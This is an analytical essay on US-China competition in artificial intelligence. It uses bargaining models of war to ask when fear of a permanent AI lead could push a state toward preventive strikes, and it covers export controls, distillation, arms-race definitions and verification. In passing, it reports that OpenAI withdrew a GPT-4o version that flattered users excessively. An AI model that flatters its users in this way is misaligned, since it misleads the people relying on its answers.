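# AI competition as ordinary rivalry or crisis: how expectations about pace and spread shape what states do

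## What separates an ordinary technology rivalry from a crisis?

States now compete in artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems. *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay by Adam Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese ones and three European. The American and Chinese governments both regard AI as important to their prosperity and military strength. Neither knows how fast AI will improve, or how long a country that made an advance could keep others from matching it.

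States will behave very differently depending on how quickly they expect AI to improve and spread. If AI improves gradually and each improvement soon reaches other countries, the competition resembles earlier ones over steel, aircraft or computers. The leading state gains profit and some military advantage, but a government that falls behind still has time to respond. If AI improves rapidly and one state can keep the results to itself, other states may fall behind permanently, and a government that expects this has a reason to act before it happens. Segal thinks AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on the path the technology takes, and that it is difficult to estimate how and when new capabilities will emerge.

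Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though authors set the threshold differently. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used that word for AI in general, so an official who uses it may just mean AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

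To make an AI model, a developer needs compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run it. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A rival without the weights can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

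These details determine what a state can hope to keep to itself. A model's weights are a file that a thief can copy, and distillation needs only the model's answers, which companies sell to customers. Chips are harder to obtain. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that algorithms leak too quickly to give a country much of an edge, while computing power gives the United States a very large one because the most advanced chips depend on American technology.

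### Pace and spread are separate questions

How fast a technology advances is a separate question from whether one country can monopolize it. A technology can advance quickly and still spread to other countries, or advance slowly and stay in one country's hands. This gives four combinations of speed and spread, and a government would fear something different in each. Speed and monopoly can look like one thing because a single scenario, described by Segal, would bring both. If building models continues to require enormous amounts of compute and capital, and if AI can speed up the development of better AI, the countries now behind may never catch up. The leader would then have a monopolizable lead, which is an advantage that its holder can stop others from matching.

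If AI improves gradually and the gains spread, a state fears that its companies and armed forces will adopt AI later than its rival's. If the gains are gradual but one state can hold on to them, other states fear growing dependence on a supplier that could cut them off in a dispute. If the gains come fast and spread, states fear that small states, insurgents and terrorists will have dangerous tools before anyone has built defences. If the gains come fast and one state can monopolize them, the others fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position, before anyone can respond.

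Gradual change can still do harm. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Europe's share of world manufacturing output rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent by 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to six per cent. That shift took a century and ended with Europeans controlling most of the world's land, but no single year would have looked like the last chance to act.

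The case where AI advances quickly and spreads widely gets less attention than it should. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) trace how advanced AI could make small wars more dangerous by drawing in great powers on opposite sides and by passing battlefield skills to terrorists. One of their examples is drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They note that so far human skill has spread, rather than AI knowledge, and that their whole argument depends on such groups obtaining capable AI systems. A government in this situation would have plenty to worry about, but attacking one rival's laboratories would do little good because many others would have the same technology.

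The combination of speed and monopoly makes waiting look dangerous. A slow monopoly might eventually look just as threatening, but it gives other states years to build a substitute or bargain for access. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman distinguish eight scenarios, but pace and spread are enough to tell a rivalry from a crisis.

Writers use "diffusion" both for rival developers catching up and for a country's own economy and armed forces adopting AI. The four combinations concern catching up, which is usually measured by catch-up time, the time a follower takes to match a capability the leader has reached.

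### The tools of ordinary rivalry

States that expect to go on competing for a long time use export controls, industrial policy and espionage.

An export control denies a rival some input that it cannot easily make. According to *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026, the United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. Scharre explained to 80,000 Hours that the rules also cover chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, because it relies on American technology. If a Chinese company designs a chip above a certain performance and has it made there, the rules forbid sending it back for use in China. Controls first cost the seller money. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025 when Washington restricted a chip designed for Chinese buyers.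 Controls delay the rival, but nobody can say in advance for how long. They give the target a reason to build its own industry, and they can be evaded. The Reuters report mentions evidence of smuggling on an unknown scale, and American concern that Chinese firms rent the forbidden chips by remote access to data centres in other countries.

Industrial policy builds up a state's own industry through subsidies, research grants, cheap energy and government orders. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion to bring chip factories to the United States. Segal describes China's version as military-civil fusion, a plan to move technologies with both civilian and military uses quickly into the People's Liberation Army. Industrial policy costs public money, some of which will go to the wrong firms. A rival may resent the subsidies, but its natural response is to subsidize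 its own firms.

Espionage is a way to steal what would be slow or expensive to develop. In AI, the targets are weights, chip designs and engineers' know-how. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a borderline case because the copier may only be querying a commercial service in breach of its terms. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that Chinese firms were in effect copying American models "for a fraction of the price". The Straits Times reports that in September the American government accused six Chinese companies of doing this, "likely with Chinese government awareness"; China's embassy has called such allegations baseless. When spying comes to light, it does some damage to the thief's diplomatic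 standing. It also leads the victim to tighten security, which slows the flow of ideas that had been reaching everyone.

Rivals can live with all this for decades because none of it is final. A state that loses access to chips can make worse ones and improve them, and one that loses secrets can steal some back. Western governments ran a joint embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, through a committee known as CoCom, for more than forty years, and it never led to war. Michael's testimony describes the same kind of rivalry. He spoke of an American lead of six to twelve months, which he hoped to extend by staying ahead on chips, power, innovation and capital, and he seemed to expect the competition to continue.

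These tools can still provoke a crisis. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan's leaders had reserves for about two years at most, and they went to war within five months. An embargo is an irritant to a government that has time to adapt, but it can bring on the attack it was meant to discourage if the government thinks its time is running out. China's leaders could see a ban on chips either way, depending on what they expect of AI.

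### The signs of a crisis

*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), a dataset of international crises, defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Researchers on the project call a case a near crisis when decision-makers perceive the threat and the time pressure but not a high probability of hostilities.

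The definition needs two changes to fit AI. "Basic values" could cover the loss of a leading industry, which is painful but ordinary, so the threat should be to the survival of the state or its government. "Hostilities" may be too narrow, because a state could cripple a rival's data centre with a cyberattack, without using armed force. In an AI crisis, then, leaders see a threat to survival, believe that time is short, and are considering force or sabotage.

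All three concern what leaders believe, so a state can be in a crisis over a danger that does not exist. They differ in how easily an outsider can observe them. Alarmed language is the easiest to find and the weakest evidence. In December 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called on Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Hegseth was asking for money, so he had a reason to sound alarmed. A date after which officials think action would come too late would be stronger evidence. The strongest would be orders to prepare a strike, or sabotage already under way, but governments hide these.

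*Striking First*, a 2006 study from the research institute RAND that takes most of its cases from American and Israeli history, distinguishes two kinds of early attack that politicians often confuse. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack is one a state launches because it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because the balance of strength is shifting toward the enemy. RAND's standard case is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. International law accepts true pre-emption as self-defence but usually condemns prevention.

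An attack on a rival's AI project would almost always be preventive, because a half-trained model poses no imminent threat and the attacker would be guessing what its owner might do with it later. According to RAND's study, the main difficulty in judging an imminent threat is poor intelligence about the enemy's plans, but threats further off are hard to judge even with good intelligence because the future itself is unsettled.

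Building a technology before a rival does requires no violence, unlike striking first. A state may race to build AGI with no thought of war, and the state most tempted to strike may be the one that expects to lose that race. The bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a destructive failure to reach a deal, explains when a state gives in to that temptation.

### Is there an AI arms race?

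Journalists and officials often call AI competition an arms race, but scholars define the term more precisely. Scharre uses the definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under that definition, states are in an arms race when two or more of them raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have foreign and defence policies that depend closely on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent.

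Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race that concern strength and dependence, but thinks the case for calling it one fails on spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Years later, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1 per cent, again citing Bloomberg's work, and that officials who call AI their top priority do not spend as if it were. An essay from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) objects to the label for other reasons, arguing that AI is not a weapon and that talk of a race is usually a way to press for bigger budgets.

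Total military spending through 2025 supports Scharre's view. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, reports that American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American spending. China's spending rose by 7.4 per cent, its largest increase in a decade but still below Wallace's threshold. China's growth from 2016 to 2025 works out at about 5.5 per cent a year, and military spending was the same share of its economy, 1.7 per cent, at the start and end of that period, whereas the share would normally rise if a country were straining to outspend a rival.

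The American budget request for 2027, about $1.5 trillion, is the first real challenge to this verdict. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts it 42 per cent above the current year. Funding for one small office for autonomous weapons would rise from $226 million to $54.6 billion. The figure for AI depends on what is counted. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a planned $29.5 billion for data centres and supercomputers, about 2 per cent of the request. MeriTalk gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined, about 4 per cent. Both shares are well above the one Scharre had in mind.

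The administration requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones, but it put both in a separate $350 billion package that needed its own vote, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In early December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that this route would probably not work, though he still hoped to find the money by other means, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The Senate committee's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

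It is also unclear whether China's AI is driving the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies its total by citing the combined threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as low stocks of munitions. Even if Congress granted the full request, Wallace's test would also require China to speed up.

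Scharre prefers two other descriptions, a security dilemma and an adoption competition. In a security dilemma, steps that a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. In an adoption competition, the advantage goes to whichever armed force learns to use technology that both can get. If American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the American military is five or ten years behind the laboratories, the laboratories' lead matters very little. This argument is persuasive as long as gains are gradual and spread, and Scharre makes it conditional on current trends holding. If a lead of a few months could turn into a monopoly, the armed forces' slow adoption would be much less reassuring.

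Military budgets also leave out a great deal of private investment. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts Amazon's investment in 2025 at $100 billion, Google's at $85 billion and Meta's at $72 billion. Scharre argues that "arms race" is an even worse name for the competition because most private AI money does not go into weapons. He is right about the name, but a rival government might still find the spending alarming, since a decisive advantage could first appear in a commercial laboratory.

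A state can attack preventively without an arms race. RAND's study classifies the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as preventive, and Iraq was far too weak to have been in an arms race with the United States.

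## Why would fear of a permanent lead tempt a state to strike first?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should do better by agreeing to something like that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war and illustrates it with two players who have $100 to divide. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each player, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. The more fighting costs, the wider the range of deals that both would prefer to it.

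A state could get the gains it hopes to win in a war from a deal instead, so the hope of those gains doesn't explain why it fights. Fearon found two good explanations for why deals fail. The first is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do and have an incentive to bluff, so they may never find terms that both would accept. AI makes this worse because algorithms are far harder to observe than data centres, which a government can count by satellite, as the online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out. The second explanation is the commitment problem. Both sides may know of a deal they prefer to war, but one of them will later have an incentive to break it, and no authority above states can make it keep its word.

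Fearon allowed that prizes nobody can divide could in principle cause wars, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that they are another commitment problem. A lead in AI may seem to be such a prize, since only one state can get there first. Two states with even chances of winning it by war could toss a coin for it and avoid the damage of fighting. If they fight anyway, it is because neither can rely on the other to accept losing the toss.

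### Why promises fail when power shifts

Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than its rival. The rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, so the rising state has reason to offer it generous terms. But those terms have to last, and the declining state can foresee that the rising state will want better ones once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", and it may do so even if it never expects an invasion. This can happen even when neither government is aggressive or mistaken about the other, and both agree on who is stronger now and who soon will be.

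Germany in 1914 is one of Fearon's examples. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise later. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear did make them much more willing to risk war.

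AI could make states' promises even harder to believe. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses some trade and cooperation with other states, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those losses. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could prove in advance that it would not abuse such an advantage. Making a large sacrifice to show good faith would not be enough, because an aggressive government would gladly make the same sacrifice. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until its lead is secure. Patell and Guest add that the people in charge may change, or change their minds once they have the power. Fearon's argument holds even without such changes, so the possibility of them makes the problem worse.

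Powell worked out when the commitment problem leads to war. The rising state can give up everything in dispute this year. For later years, it can credibly offer only what it would still be willing to give after growing stronger. If these offers together are worth less to the declining state than fighting now, every bargain fails, even though both sides know all the facts. This happens when the shift in power in one period is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could have won by fighting. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to cause war, provided that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present.

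### A simplified model

A simplified version of Fearon's model illustrates how the size, likelihood and duration of an AI lead combine. Suppose everything that two states dispute this year is worth 1, and the same disputes in all later years are worth F. The declining state would win a war today with probability w, and the winner takes everything from then on. The war would also inflict losses of c on the declining state, so fighting now is worth w(1 + F) − c to it.

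If the states stay at peace, each one's share in later years matches its chance of winning a war. With probability q, power shifts, and the declining state's share falls by d. It stays down for a fraction s of the future, until the state catches up. The most that the rising state can do to keep the peace is to give up the whole of this year's stake, so the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + F(w − q·s·d). The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than that, which simplifies to:

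q·F·s·d > 1 − w + c

The left side is the loss the declining state expects from the shift. On the right, 1 − w is the extra share it could have had this year by accepting the offer, and c is the cost of the war.

Suppose the future is worth nine times as much as this year (F = 9), a war today would be an even fight (w = 0.5), and the shift would cut the declining state's share from a half to a twentieth (d = 0.45).

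| What the declining state expects | q | s | Expected loss | Attack pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain, permanent lead | 1 | 1 | 4.05 | 3.55 |
| A certain lead lasting a ninth of the future | 1 | 1/9 | 0.45 | never pays |
| A permanent lead that is 20 per cent likely | 0.2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

In a numerical example, a state that is certain its rival will gain a permanent lead would accept war losses worth more than a third of everything in dispute, now and later. If the lead is temporary, the rival's concession this year outweighs what the state would lose from the lead, and the state would keep the peace even if fighting did it no damage.

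The declining state does slightly better in this model than in Fearon's. In his, the rising state exploits its rival's fear of war to reduce the rival's share until the rival barely prefers peace to fighting. With the numbers in the first row, the declining state would then get nothing after this year, and it would gain by attacking at any cost below 4.

The table also assumes that the shift comes all at once. Suppose instead that the declining state's chance of winning fell by 4.5 points a year for ten years, and that each year counts for a tenth less than the one before. Fighting now would be worth 5, before subtracting the damage from the war. Taking the whole of this year's stake and fighting next year would be worth about 5.1. Waiting on these terms is also worth more in every later year, so the rising state can always offer its rival enough to put off the war. The declining state's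 eventual loss is just as large and permanent, but it never faces a last chance to act.

Powell also describes a different risk in slow rivalries, where a state may find that deterring its rival indefinitely costs more than a war to remove the threat. President Eisenhower raised this worry in 1953, writing to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. AI rivalry is still far less expensive for governments, at a few per cent of the record American defence request.

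### What the terms mean for AI

The probability q is the declining state's estimate of how likely its rival's AI is to bring a large, sudden gain in power. The fraction s depends on how long the declining state would take to catch up. Because the model multiplies the two, a 20 per cent chance of a permanent lead gives the state as much reason to attack as a certain lead that lasts for a fifth of the future. With the numbers above, attacking is not worthwhile, whatever the losses from war, unless q times s is more than about 12 per cent. A state that expects to copy its rival's models within a year or two therefore has little reason to fight over them.

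The loss d depends on how much AI would actually improve a state's ability to win wars, or to get its way because it could win them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons to think people overestimate this improvement. Armies already adapt to deny each other easy victories, and they would do the same against an opponent aided by a perfectly intelligent AI.

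A state must also be fairly strong already to have much to protect. It cannot lose more than its current share, so with F at 9, a state with a one-in-ten chance or less of winning a war today never gains by attacking. The model's case for striking first therefore applies to China, the United States and perhaps Russia, but not to the many countries already far behind. Leaders who care mainly about the present also have less reason to fight. If F were 1, even the certain, permanent lead in the table would not justify a war that did no damage.

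Nuclear weapons make c enormous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit them with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since each side could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked. In the example, no combination of q, s and d makes an attack worthwhile once c reaches 4, and a state that lost its cities would lose far more than everything in dispute. If an attack were sure to bring nuclear retaliation, fear of a permanent lead could not justify it.

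An attacker might hope, however, that a limited strike would stay limited. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for the attacker, and the strike would otherwise mean no loss. If a rival is certain to gain a permanent lead, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 3.55 per cent. If the lead is only 20 per cent likely, that chance must be below 0.31 per cent. By comparison, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even (Katzke and Futerman, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, 2025).

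This reasoning is weaker if leaders think that staying at peace would destroy their state as surely as a war would. The stakes then include the state's survival, so F and the loss both grow, and c is no longer far larger than they are. Patell and Guest think a government in that position might see the risk of nuclear war as worth taking. Much depends on whether AI could ever make a nuclear power's weapons useless. Fearon took up that question in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues.

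The model leaves out several things, most of which would make attack less attractive. It assumes that a successful attack stops the shift completely. If an attack on a rival's AI programme prevented only half the loss, the break-even cost in the first row would fall from 3.55 to about 1.5, and it is doubtful that an attack would achieve even that. The model also gives the state only one chance to decide. A state that could find out whether the shift was real and still strike in time would often do better to wait. The model doesn't address how leaders act when they cannot estimate q.

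The effect of attitudes to risk is harder to judge. In the model, a gamble is worth exactly its average result to a government. A cautious government would dislike the all-or-nothing gamble of war, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have enjoyed such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception. But when q is uncertain, peace is also a gamble, with a small chance of subjugation, so caution could push a government towards war or peace. Even if the condition were met, war would not be certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

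### Does the case for racing also make a case for attacking?

Those who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing depends on three assumptions, though they take no view on whether these are true. Superintelligence must bring a sudden leap in military power, because other states could keep up with gradual gains. The leap must be large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments must understand all this and put their own survival first. A rival government that shares these assumptions about an American project has a reason to stop it by force.

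Katzke and Futerman expect such a rival to consider limited strikes on data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They call these strikes pre-emptive, though in RAND's terms they would be preventive.

They see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and they don't think any of them helps. Rivals might fail to realize what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its project, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would reveal a project of that size. Or rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, which implies a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't help either. If rivals can steal the results, the American lead disappears. Good security, which raises s in the model,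 gives them more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman in effect assume that q and s are both close to 1 and that the declining state would lose nearly everything, which is the first row of the table or something worse. Their conclusion follows if the rival thinks it can limit the harm it would suffer by attacking. They argue that it might, because both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. The rival could also count on its own nuclear weapons to restrain American retaliation, but only while they still worked, which gives it a reason to strike early.

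The argument is much weaker against someone who favours racing as insurance. Racing costs far less than war, so the same belief can justify racing without justifying an attack. If a permanent lead is 20 per cent likely, the expected loss is 0.81. A research programme that cost 0.5 and prevented this loss would be worthwhile, but a war would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.31. The trap applies to people who are confident that the winner will take everything, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote as expecting "complete dominance". It need not apply to a government that thinks such a lead unlikely but wants to be safe, provided that its rivals also think it unlikely.

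Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine, so even quite imperfect inspections could give the two enough trust. But this result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect the lone racer to risk war, loss of control over its own AI and the end of its democracy.

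In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think that losing control of superintelligence would be terrible enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they are nearly level and the winner would gain a great deal, racing is the only stable outcome unless they give the danger of losing control very great weight. Between these cases is a trust dilemma, in which each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

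Roussel and colleagues do not let either state attack, and adding that option changes which situations look dangerous. In a close race, each state can hope to win, so it has less reason to fear a permanent lead or to start a war. As the gap widens, the follower loses that hope, and racing harder no longer helps. The follower would be most tempted to attack when it had just concluded that it could not catch up but still thought it could stop the leader.

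## Does uncertainty restrain states or alarm them?

A government may never be certain that it cannot catch up. In the condition for attack, the chance of a permanent lead is a known number, but officials studying a rival's laboratories could defend an estimate of 2 per cent as easily as one of 50. Their doubt may restrain or alarm them, depending largely on how much they think they would lose by waiting.

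### The value and the price of waiting

Uncertainty usually discourages war, because the damage from a war is certain and begins at once, while the danger it would remove may never arrive. A state that waits also learns more. The rival's breakthrough may prove ordinary, or the state's own companies may match it.

Suppose, on the scale used earlier, that a state loses 0.7 in all if it attacks and 4.05 if a rival gains a permanent lead. If the lead is 20 per cent likely and the state has to decide now, it attacks, because its expected loss if it does not attack is 0.81. If it can wait a year, find out whether the threat is real and attack only then, it attacks one time in five, and its expected loss falls to 0.14. A real lead may become too secure to attack during that year, but waiting is still better unless the chance of that is above 84 per cent.

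The case for waiting weakens quickly as the threat becomes more likely. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will gain a permanent lead, the state should attack at once when it sees more than a 21 per cent chance of losing the opportunity to do so. Waiting could be hard to justify with AI, because the clearest evidence of a permanent lead, such as a rival's models improving themselves with little human help, might appear only when it was too late to act.

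A government that waits may also learn less than it hopes. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an online essay, argues that uncertainty about AI will persist because even experts disagree about what current systems can do and some research is secret. The essay still favours restraint, arguing that a bid for dominance is a dangerous gamble when nobody can predict the outcome. But leaders who cannot learn more may assume the worst. In the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, a state prepares for an attack when it cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or offence.

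In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation. He concludes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also deter leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. The example above suggests that leaders have more reason to wait if they doubt the danger is real, and more reason to act if they are unsure how long an attack will remain possible.

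### Beliefs matter more than the technology

In his chapter for the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, Mueller defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself. He argues that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability between states than what decision-makers believe about it. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival is months away from being able to destroy his nuclear forces has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

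Beliefs can also restrain states. Perry World House expects only small military gains from being first, and points out that governments that share this view will have less reason for secrecy or haste. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy what China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI developed by a private company.

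Governments have some influence over the danger, because what they say about AI affects what their rivals expect. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller's colleague David Frelinger speaks of "self-induced fears" about AGI, which arise because the whole contest depends on expectations. An American official may describe the competition as a race with one winner in order to persuade Congress, but officials in Beijing can hear the speech too.

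### Projects that a rival cannot see

In the commitment problem, each side knows how power is about to shift. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observed that most large, rapid shifts in power happen because a state decides to invest in weapons, and its rivals may not detect the investment.

The outcome depends first on how much a new weapon would shift power. If the weapon would harm the rival less than a preventive war would, the rival tolerates it. If it would do more harm than a war and the rival is sure to notice the investment, the threat of war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. War becomes possible when the shift is large and the investment is hard to detect. The state may then hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without firm evidence.

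In a simplified version, a state can give up 1.5 to start a secret project that would gain it 4 and make its rival lose 4. The rival would lose 1 by attacking, and the attack would do damage worth 2 to the state and stop any project. If the rival has more than about a 42 per cent chance of detecting a project, the state expects to lose by starting one, so there is no project and no war.

Below that level, both sides have to be unpredictable. If the rival never attacked without evidence, the state would build, but if the state always built, the rival would always attack. When the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the state builds about a third of the time, and the rival attacks about a third of the time when it has found nothing. Three-quarters of those attacks hit a state that has no project. If the rival lost only 0.5 by attacking, seven-eighths of those attacks would hit a state with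 no project, because a government that loses less by attacking will do so on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders feared that Iraq would obtain nuclear weapons, expected an easy victory and attacked without conclusive evidence. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

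AI fits this theory only partly. A cyberattack on a data centre might seem cheap and deniable, and mistaken attacks are most common under those conditions. But a rival watching AI would rarely find nothing. It would see dozens of large data centres, nearly all with a commercial purpose, and would not know which, if any, was training the system it feared. An inspector could report that Iraq had no centrifuges running, but nobody could give similar reassurance about a country whose companies train new models all year.

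The theory also helps to explain why American companies build so openly. In the model, a state builds openly only if it expects no attack, either because its rival doubts that the shift in power will be large or because attacking would be too damaging for the rival. Both explanations are plausible for a nuclear power whose technology has so far spread to others, but China could come to expect a large shift even if satellites showed nothing new.

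### Is a slow approach to AGI more dangerous than a fast one?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, argues that if hidden progress is the danger, a state might be safer getting through the uncertain period quickly. She expects AGI, which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, in 15 to 30 years. She reasons that the longer governments do not know what their rivals can do, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

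Kreps also hopes that governments could use AGI itself to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and that rivals whose forecasts agreed would misread each other less often. She wants governments and companies to build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, rather than have a single world body run one.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He says companies in a race cut corners on safety, and gives examples from 2025. Developers had once held some models back for many months, but were now giving outside testers a few days or weeks. OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it.

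Brundage thinks governments in such a race would have too little time to avert a war. During the Cold War, the two sides spent years developing theories of deterrence, holding talks and building contacts between their armed forces. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike "even with incomplete information". Automated weapons could also escalate a clash before any leader understood it.

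The two disagree partly because they have different periods in mind. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can reasonably worry about decades of suspicion. If Brundage's date is nearly right, the uncertain period is already short, and hurrying would shorten it very little. By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so the calmer years may owe as much to the balance of power as to better information.

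### How much can rivals see?

Kreps's argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. She assumes that governments and competing companies can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of computing clusters and companies' descriptions of their models, even if the designs remain secret. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy.

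Brundage expects almost as much transparency by default, but explains why it would not be enough. Governments can estimate a rival's computing power, but one country may operate a data centre in another, and it is hard to verify what a cluster is doing. Better algorithms, which are harder to observe than chips, can also make the same chips far more productive. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so real verification would mean intruding on a state's military and commercial secrets.

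A state may not even know enough about its own companies to reassure a rival. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how closely to supervise their AI industries. In each period until AGI arrives, they then decide whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that does not supervise its industry closely cannot prove that it is complying, even when it is. Verification also becomes less effective in the model as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. This result bears directly on Kreps's case for speed.

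In a simple example, restraint is worth 1 a year to each side, cheating brings a single gain of 2, and a state caught cheating loses the value of restraint for all the remaining years. If cheats have an even chance of being caught, the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain while AGI is more than four years away. With less than two years left, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Kreps's argument needs both speed and transparency, but speed weakens the agreements that transparency is supposed to support.

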